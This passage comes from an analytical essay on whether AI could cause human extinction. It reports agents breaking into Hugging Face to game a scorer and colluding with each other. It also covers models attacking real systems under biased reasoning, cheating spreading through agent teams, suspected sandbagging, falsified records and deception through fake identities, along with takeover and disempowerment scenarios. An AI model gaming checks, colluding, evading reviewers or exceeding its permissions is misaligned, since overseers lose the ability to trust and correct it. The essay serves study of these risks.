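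OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents made contact with one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and many had been assigned an impossible task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked and trick it into passing them. Their written reasoning shows that they knew this was outside their instructions and unethical. They took part because they thought it would be useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

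This fits the first two steps closely. OpenAI wanted agents that solve hard problems, but training rewards a passing score. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that earlier training had already rewarded one of the models for complex cheating, which reinforced the behavior. Of the test's 989 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

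The evidence on the third step is mixed. The agents looked for access, information and allies, none of which was part of the task, and at least a fifth of those studied showed clear interest in falsifying records of what they had done. In the cases the investigators saw, the falsified records were meant to deceive the scorer, not a person. But the agents didn't put their own survival first. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, and a few crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the rest. Activity against Hugging Face also fell sharply after it had produced little that helped with the scorer, though many of the agents had finished running by then. The agents treated access as a means to a passing score, as instrumental convergence predicts, but that goal was so limited that access soon stopped being useful to them.

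In its alignment assessment of four incidents involving its own models, Anthropic found two recurring faults. One was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that would have required it to stop. The models had been told in their prompts that the exercises had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

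The three models that Anthropic studied in depth failed in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 kept insisting that it was in a simulation despite strong signs that it was attacking real systems. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs, it usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. An internal research model stopped once it realised that the systems were real, but it kept going in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission. When researchers added clues that it did not have permission, it went ahead much less often.

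Anthropic reported that none of the models pursued a goal beyond its assigned exercise or tried to hide what it had done. The company then searched about 481 million records of other model runs and found no other case as bad. In July, it had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. It later decided it had trusted those statements too much. METR is investigating independently, so the interpretation may change again.

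The agents in all these cases were told to break into something as an exercise, and they ran without some of the safeguards in customers' versions. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Milder cases have occurred elsewhere. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered models used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. The rate of such incidents can't be calculated without knowing how many tasks the agents performed.

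### Tools, designed aims and human values

Many researchers, including the "tool" cluster in Field's survey, expect AI to remain a tool without drives of its own. Animals evolved a will to survive because those without one left no descendants, whereas a model learns to predict text or fix software, and nothing in that process favours survival for its own sake. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine will develop a desire to rule, but the argument from misalignment does not depend on such a desire. A system trained to finish long tasks has a reason to keep running until it has finished, and companies are building such systems because customers want work done without supervision. The Hugging Face agents, for example, attacked a company although they had no evident wish to live.

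Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who founded AMI Labs, argues that engineers can build an AI's aims into its design. The kind of system he favours would choose whichever action best met objectives its makers had specified, including guardrails. He considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", Axios reports, though he also calls any such guess a wild one. His proposal would deal with the first step, since the makers would know what they had asked for. But they could still ask for the wrong thing, like the engineer who rewarded the robot for every inch off the ground. A guardrail against harming people would also work only if the system recognised harm in situations its makers didn't foresee, which it would presumably have to learn to do. Today's frontier models are not built this way, so even if the plan succeeded completely, we would learn little from it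 about the systems that Hubinger and Coxon helped to make.

A third group of optimists argues that language models already have a good understanding of what people value. Older warnings often described a machine that followed an instruction literally and missed the point. Present models rarely do that. They were trained on millions of descriptions of kindness, fraud and regret, and can usually identify which actions a person would object to. Developers then need only train them to act on this knowledge, which should be easier than teaching morality from scratch.

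That last bit of training is the difficult part. The agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had noted that it was unethical, and Anthropic mentions that Claude Fable 5 fixed prices in a business test after describing price-fixing as wrong. Evidently, a model can know human values without following them. This knowledge still helps, because a model that can recognise a wrong can respond to a reminder, as Opus 4.7 did when it saw that it had no authorisation.

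Others object that the argument assumes an AI that wants as much as possible of one thing. People aren't like this, and neither are current models, which balance instructions, rules and habits. An AI content with a reasonable amount of several things would have little to gain from fighting humanity. But the incidents show that a limited aim offers less protection than it seems to, since the aim in them was only to pass one test. An AI that can't achieve a limited aim can always find a reason to try again. The harm in the incidents was also limited, though, and it largely stopped when it no longer served the aim. An AI would remove humanity altogether only if people stood in its way over a long period, and that does seem to require a large or open-ended aim. Companies might supply such an aim by asking a superintelligence to run a business or a research programme for years.

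### Experiments on cheating and deception

The largest recent study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), concerns cheating. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty automatic test. The only way to pass that test was to write code tailored to it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

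When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

After seeing a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94% of AI agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one comparison, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

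Vaid also linked 256 agents in networks, where each saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat. Within three more rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These results suggest that companies can't learn how a model will behave in a group by testing it alone. They also don't fit well with the second step of the argument, which describes a system with one settled aim. Vaid's agents had the same model and rule throughout, but behaved well or badly depending on what they had just read. The habit of cheating was also not very durable. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the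 figure was 39%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not be due to Anthropic's methods, since Vaid notes that another team found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how it begins. In a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs, the cheating began without being planted, when one agent found a flaw in the automatic checker and others picked up the trick from a shared library. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to. About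 24% warned others and filed complaints, according to tbreak, but they could not enforce the rule. In one run, the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems, then used fake proofs to clear the other 34 in 27 minutes.

Earlier experiments on deception were somewhat encouraging. In 2025 OpenAI trained two models to consult written principles against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions, such as hiding something from the user, fell from 13% to 0.4% for its o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). That summer OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own misalignment tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that no model was egregiously misaligned, though several did worrying things in simulations with some safeguards turned off.

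Critics of such work say that the set-ups are contrived, and in several respects they are right. Researchers usually choose situations that encourage misbehaviour, so it occurs far more often than customers would see. The models may also be role-playing from texts they were trained on. A paper from Anthropic, quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), found signs that data from earlier alignment papers, including one by Hubinger, had influenced some of its results. A model that treats a test as a game may do things it would not do in a real situation.

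Models' ability to recognize a test can also make results look too good, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that this could explain part of the improvement in o3. Both problems affect real incidents less, but in those incidents nobody randomly assigned what each agent was exposed to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the OpenAI agents probably found one another only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they corrupted each other. Vaid's design can measure how much agents corrupt each other in a toy problem, because the experimenter decides what each agent sees.

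### What the companies report about their newest models

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and safety test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

| Behaviour in tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
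| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits target planted beside a very hard task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused harm such as unauthorised payments in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Did something a user would strongly object to in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

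The first two rows come closest to testing whether a model accepts correction. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra can't simply have been trained on them. The last row covers 54,218 tasks taken from OpenAI's own work, and neither model seemed to be carrying out a broader misaligned plan in any of them. The remaining rate of misaligned actions, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting files without asking, is small at 0.063%, but a million similar tasks would produce about 630 of them.

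The same document also includes less comforting results. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, in some cases creating fake identities to deceive software developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. The added instruction helped a lot, but people giving orders to a superintelligence would have to think of every such instruction beforehand.

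The institute could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that the environment was fake had affected its actions. Apollo Research, which ran the data-falsification test, found that Astra mentioned being tested in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions are not substantial evidence either way. Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said publicly that he was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety tasks it disliked. OpenAI says it would probably fail to catch a model that did this covertly.

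Anthropic's documents also contain evidence for both sides. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company called the model the best-aligned it had released and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true if failures become rarer while each one can do more damage, which is the fourth step of the argument. One of the company's risk reports had rated the overall danger from misaligned models "very low, but higher than for previous models". By the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low". The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed and often critical review.

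Awareness of tests is rising in Anthropic's models as well. The company's researchers looked inside the models for signs that they regarded a situation as a test and let this shape what they did, and found such signs in 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates how this awareness changes a model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether to adjust the results up or down.

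Newer Claude models also did better when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. Yet Anthropic's tests before the release of Mythos 5 had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, and expects that other gaps in its testing remain. A superintelligence would meet many situations that nobody had thought to test, and some, such as a real chance to take control, can't be simulated convincingly for a system that is good at recognising simulations.

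## Whether such an AI could kill everyone

A disaster could kill nearly all of the world's roughly 8 billion people without causing extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, calculates in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave only 8,000, a disaster would have to kill 99.9999% of people.

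The last survivors would be the hardest to kill. Most people live in or near towns and depend on electricity and deliveries, so an attack on those systems would reach them early. The people left would be on remote islands, at polar stations or in farming communities that need little from outside, and many would know by then that something was wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a prediction of extinction therefore has to identify a cause of terrible harm and also explain why nobody stopped the harm from spreading, why no group was out of reach and why the survivors could not adapt. Evidence for one of these points does not establish the others.

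Humanity's long record of survival is less reassuring than it seems. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, considers extinction unlikely but possible, and notes that some cataclysms of the distant past might have wiped people out if they had happened today. The record also consists of natural disasters, in which no opponent was looking for survivors.

### What RAND found

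The best-known attempt to work out whether AI could kill everyone is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025. Vermeer's team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove it by studying three possible means of extinction. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count catastrophes that left any survivors. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the conclusions.

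| Means | Conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | no plausible way to cause extinction | too few warheads for so dispersed a population |
| Engineered disease | the team could not rule it out | communities that isolate themselves |
| Deliberate heating of the climate | a true extinction threat, but with an unclear role for AI | production on a huge scale, hidden from monitoring |

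Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. The RAND team estimated that even if an AI launched them all at the places with the most to burn, the explosions and fires would throw up less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. It also estimated that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Such a war would still be the worst event in history. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, points out that RAND took seriously two of the ways AI might start a nuclear war, by deceiving leaders or by gaining control of the weapons.

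Not everyone agrees with RAND about nuclear war. In October 2026, a study in the medical journal The Lancet listed nuclear war and malicious use of AI among 17 global threats to human health. Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) reported that either could end humanity this century, and Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) added that the likelihood of both remains low. The AI warning concerns people who use AI to do harm, and the date it gives, 2100, is more than sixty years after Hubinger's.

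RAND found disease more worrying. It thought that engineered pathogens could kill nearly everyone they infected, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the debate about AI risk, includes a speaker who doubts that AI adds much, because making such a weapon takes practical expertise that a model can't supply. That became harder to believe in 2025, when OpenAI raised its rating of how much its models could help a beginner.

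The team concluded that warming from carbon dioxide could not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It doesn't explain what an AI would do that a determined government could not do by itself.

Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it. This is less reassuring than his initial hypothesis that no convincing extinction scenario exists. He found one scenario he could not rule out and another that might refute his hypothesis. He was also sceptical of numerical forecasts and gave none, so his findings don't provide a probability to compare with Hubinger's.

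The report mostly examines each method separately, which may make extinction look harder than it is. It acknowledges that a capable enemy might combine several methods, so that no single one would have to reach everyone, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. But that disaster could come centuries after Hubinger's decade ends in 2036.

### Power, chips and repairs

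RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

RAND thought extinction would take a deliberate and sustained effort in all three of its scenarios, because the AI would have to deal with the survivors after society had collapsed. Many worried researchers instead expect an AI to harm people as a side effect of pursuing something else, which would not meet the requirement that it have extinction as its objective.

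At present, the hardest step for such an AI looks to be keeping itself running without people. AI runs on chips in data centres, and people supply the electricity, replace the parts and repair the cooling. If enough of them died, RAND expects that this infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down". In the optimistic case in *Why They Disagree*, superintelligence arrives before machines that can sustain themselves, so an AI that destroyed civilisation would die out with it and leave some humans alive.

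This argument offers only moderate comfort about what an AI would choose to do. An AI might spare people because it needs them, but only if it aims to stay in operation and understands what that requires. During the Hugging Face break-in, some agents ended their own runs to get information for the others. The argument is much stronger as a claim about what is physically possible, because an AI whose servers have lost power can't pursue the last survivors, whatever its goals, and neither can a terrorist who was relying on it.

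An AI's dependence on people would protect them only until robots could run power stations, mines and chip factories, and an AI could wait until then. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raised the possibility that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, though it expected their benefits to outweigh the risks in most settings. A robot that can carry boxes is still a long way from an economy that can build more robots and the chips to run them. For everyone to be dead by 2036, either machines must reach that point by then, or the AI must have a way to kill everyone before its power fails. A superintelligence might design better factories very quickly, but people or machines would still have to build them.

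### Where capabilities stand

The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control. Axios lists gaining access to real-world systems among the abilities that would have to get much better first. Models already have some of this ability, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. But that doesn't show that an AI could take over a missile base or a power grid, which may be better defended.

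In RAND's terms, the break-in is a step towards controlling physical systems, and GPT-6 Astra's use of false identities in a test is a small sign of the ability to deceive. Neither is much evidence about whether an AI could operate without people. A model that takes over a power company's computers can turn off the electricity, but it still needs people to replace a burnt-out transformer.

### "But how?"

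Gary Marcus, the AI critic, thinks that the people who warn of extinction have skipped this step. In his September article *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he granted for the sake of argument that machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over. He wrote that one would still have to explain how that leads to everyone's death, and that he had never seen anyone in the worried camp do so "with nuance and sophistication". He considered Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt but found that part of it weak. He also complained that people who are in effect predicting a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about how wars work.

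The journalist Josh Marshall similarly wrote in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* that most of the insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields the disaster would come from. This is a fair criticism of their authority. Training language models gives no special insight into how disease spreads on remote islands, so Hubinger's job qualifies him better to judge whether alignment is solved than whether an AI could kill everyone.

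The letter *Existential risk*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, raised a similar question in 2023, the year of the statement on extinction. Its author planned to ask people he respected how AI could create such a risk. Marcus gave part of an answer that year in an AFP interview carried by Taipei Times (2023). He said that people might use AI to manipulate markets, that a country might blame the wrong enemy, and that the quarrel might end in nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know", he added. RAND's work on nuclear weapons gives a reason for his hesitation, because some people would survive even if all of this happened.

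*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) responds to people who keep asking how AI could kill everyone. It groups the possibilities by who intends to kill: a state, another institution, a small group of people, the AI or nobody. In one story, countries hand their border defences to drones with fixed rules for retaliation, and small clashes escalate into a war that the leaders cannot stop. In another, robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a disease.

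These stories make it easier to see how AI could contribute to a catastrophe, but they don't fully answer Marcus. Critch and Tsimerman count the death of "all or almost all" humans. The first story ends with almost all people dead and the second with most people dead, but neither explains what happens to the rest. Public accounts have a good reason to be vague about weapons, since publishing a workable plan would be dangerous, and Sienicki and Sienicki leave such details out on purpose. But those details aren't needed to discuss how an AI would deal with a community that has cut itself off, and the published accounts offer the least on that point.

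### The stronger player

The usual reply is that the demand is unreasonable. A beginner playing Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human, can be sure he will lose without knowing which moves will beat him. If he could predict them, he would be as good as the program. The Existential Risk Observatory similarly objects that RAND's researchers tried to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than themselves and gave no reason why it would use only three methods.

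This is a good argument against treating a failure to think of a route as proof that none exists. A scientist in 1900 could not have described a nuclear bomb. It is a much worse argument for a high probability, as a small calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence would have some way of killing everyone. She also thinks that if a way existed, people would have an 80% chance of failing to find it, and that if none existed they would be certain to fail. Once she learns that they have failed, her estimate should be

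(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%.

Someone who started at 5% would go down to about 4%. The chess argument explains why neither person should change her estimate much, but it gives neither a reason to raise it, so the 50% and the 5% need some other basis. The difference matters because dividing this one estimate by ten also divides the overall probability of extinction by ten.

Chess also differs from extinction in ways that weaken the comparison. The beginner knows he will lose because the two sides start with equal pieces and Stockfish has beaten better players many times. Skill can't make up for every disadvantage, since a player with only a king left cannot checkmate anyone. RAND was trying to find out whether an AI would have the means to cause extinction. A commenter on the Observatory's reply objected similarly that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and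 asked for one example of a strategy that would work.

A player can also win at chess without taking every piece, so the chess comparison gives much stronger support to the claim that a superintelligence would get its way than to the claim that no one would survive.

The Observatory's better argument is that an AI could take control first and kill people later, if it wanted to. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. As an example, the Observatory cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and led the country to surrender. An AI in control could get people to do its work, including building its robots and killing one another. It would not need to hurry, so remote communities and its early dependence on human repairs would be much smaller obstacles.

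One surrender is weak evidence that taking control requires little force. An army was also invading the Netherlands, and Britain fought on even though bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians there over the following year, a larger share of the population. Still, this route, which RAND's scenarios left out, is probably the most plausible way for an AI to become able to kill everyone. The sudden event would then be a loss of control rather than extinction, which would follow only if the AI had a reason to cause it. If an AI gained control in 2034 and the last human died in 2200, Christiano's fear would have come true, but Hubinger's sentence would still be false.

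### Losing power slowly

Humanity could also lose control without any attack. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", which Critch and Tsimerman summarise as people slowly losing control of the large systems they depend on, such as politics, the economy and culture.

Those systems serve people partly because they need them. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and its soldiers' obedience has to take some account of what they want, and a company has to attract workers and customers. If AI did the work, fought the wars and eventually made most of the purchases, governments and companies could neglect people with little harm to themselves. Each step towards this might look sensible, because a firm that kept human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a minister who ignored better advice from an AI would do worse than one who took it. This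 could happen without anyone building a hostile machine, even if the AI systems did exactly what their owners asked.

Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which this leads to unintended mass death. Robots become common helpers, gain legal rights and then take over most jobs and political offices. Land becomes more valuable under solar panels than under crops, and people who no longer have money or votes cannot stop the change. Most of those who remain starve. The story goes from office chatbots in 2026 to a robot workforce in 2030. That looks far too fast even for the legal changes alone, but the order of events does not depend on the dates.

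This story challenges RAND's finding that extinction would have to be deliberate, though that finding applied only to the three methods RAND studied. People have wiped out many species without meaning to, by taking over their habitat. But those species often had small ranges, while rats and pigeons have thrived in human cities. Humans are about as widespread and adaptable as any large animal. Machines would have to change nearly all of the Earth's surface before people could no longer grow food anywhere, and that is hard to imagine by 2036.

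Many people who speak of "doom" do not think it requires this last stage. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could be alive and even prosperous but permanently disempowered, if they had no realistic way to regain their influence. Someone who cares mainly about what humanity could become may consider that nearly as bad as extinction.

The difficult part is establishing that disempowerment would be permanent. People delegate to machines and institutions all the time, and they can usually reverse the decision. A hospital that uses AI to plan its staffing can go back to doing it by hand if it still employs people who know how, and a parliament can reject an AI's advice if its members understand the alternatives. Disempowerment is therefore better measured by how much of AI's work people could take back, and how much they would lose by trying, than by the share of work that AI does.

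## Whether there would be time to notice and respond

An AI able to kill everyone would still fail if people stopped it first, so the risk depends on how much warning they get and how quickly they can act. AI might take over AI research and compress years of progress into months, or it might spread through society much as electricity and the internet did, with institutions adapting along the way. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes the same split. Some observers expect full automation of AI research and a rapid acceleration that people would struggle to understand or control, while others see "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

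### The feedback loop

The first picture goes back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". In this loop, a model writes code, runs experiments and suggests improvements, and the next model, being better, does all of this faster.

AI that speeds up AI research won't necessarily cause an explosion in capability, because researchers solve the easy problems first and the remaining ones are harder. Progress accelerates only if each gain speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next gain. As an invented example, suppose the first doubling of AI's capability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast but the next doubling 1.2 times as hard. Each doubling then takes 0.8 times as long as the one before (1.2 ÷ 1.5), so the second takes 9.6 months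 and the third 7.7. The first five take about 40 months and the next five about 13, compared with 60 months for five doublings at the original pace. If each doubling instead makes the next 1.8 times as hard, the second takes 14.4 months and the third 17.3, so progress slows even as AI contributes more to research.

The loop also has bottlenecks. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it back, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole project would go only ten times as fast. *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and that staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. The company now also has Claude check every proposed change to its code. This eases the bottleneck, but human review is also a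 safeguard, and a company in a hurry has a reason to do less of it.

Computing power is a harder limit to get round. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. A model's capability depends on both the computing power used in training and the quality of its algorithms, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at perhaps tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty.

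By this reasoning, the bottlenecks are severe, because making researchers ten times as fast would only double the rate of progress. AI's help would also have to keep growing just to maintain that faster rate. But the same reasoning makes a measured doubling more alarming than it sounds, because AI would already have changed research a great deal.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the best-known version of the second picture. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

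Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that people often run together. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. People start to use the products, and much later they reorganise their work around them. Each stage has its own speed, and in fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to lag decades behind what the technology can do. Even a free improvement can spread slowly. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that fewer than 1% of non-paying ChatGPT users, and fewer than 7% of paying ones, were using OpenAI's reasoning models on a given day.

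Their case against a sudden loss of control rests on the difference between intelligence and power. People are no cleverer by nature than they were ten thousand years ago, but they can do far more because they have tools, knowledge and institutions. In the same way, a brilliant AI has little power until somebody gives it money, access or authority. Companies have reason to hand these over slowly, because an unreliable system loses them customers and gets them sued, and regulators can insist on proof of safety first.

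Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put resilience, a society's ability to limit damage and recover from it, ahead of attempts to foresee and prevent every disaster. They would strengthen defences at the point where harm happens instead of relying on the model to refuse harmful requests. A model often can't detect that the person requesting an email is a fraudster, for instance, but the recipient's email filter can look for signs of fraud. They also oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, since one failure or theft could then do enormous damage and few defenders would have comparable tools.

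Resilience of this kind suits harms that happen repeatedly and leave people able to learn from them. It offers less protection against a harm that nobody survives or a loss of power that nobody can reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that an AI would need a great deal of power to cause either, and that people would see the AI gaining it.

The argument also allows for AI that improves itself. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that recursive self-improvement, if it comes, would not be an exception to these patterns. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) explains why he is "not losing sleep" over it. But he also calls the framework correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity", so the two sides partly disagree about whether a discontinuity is coming.

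How much time there would be to respond depends heavily on whether AI has to spread through society before it can be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had not spread anywhere, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not have prevented the attack. But the damage was small, which the normal-technology view would also predict, because the agents controlled little that mattered.

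### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

*Are AI existential risks real* (Brookings, July 2025) argued that there was "plenty of time" to solve alignment because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could do AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. Such evidence appeared less than a year later.

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which its AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, which cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

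Models' judgement about what to try next has improved more slowly. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would do instead. A second model, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. In a repeat of the test with 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So in the spring of 2026, using AI to improve AI still required people.

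Anthropic's most quoted figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In March, the median estimate among 130 of its research staff was that AI had quadrupled their output. METR (2026) compares that with an estimate of about double from its own research, and notes that both sources urge a great deal of caution. People are poor judges of how long a job would have taken them without help.

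METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough outside check, found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigators spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed staff about fifteen times. Their public evidence is an index of combined benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

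The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits that limit and reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly. An index of test scores can't show whether AI has become twice as good at choosing research questions or at anything else that is hard to score.

It also can't show why the scores rose. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length, and then held steady. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If Anthropic got the same benefit later, each company has had one speed-up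 and neither has an accelerating loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits this explanation. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models.

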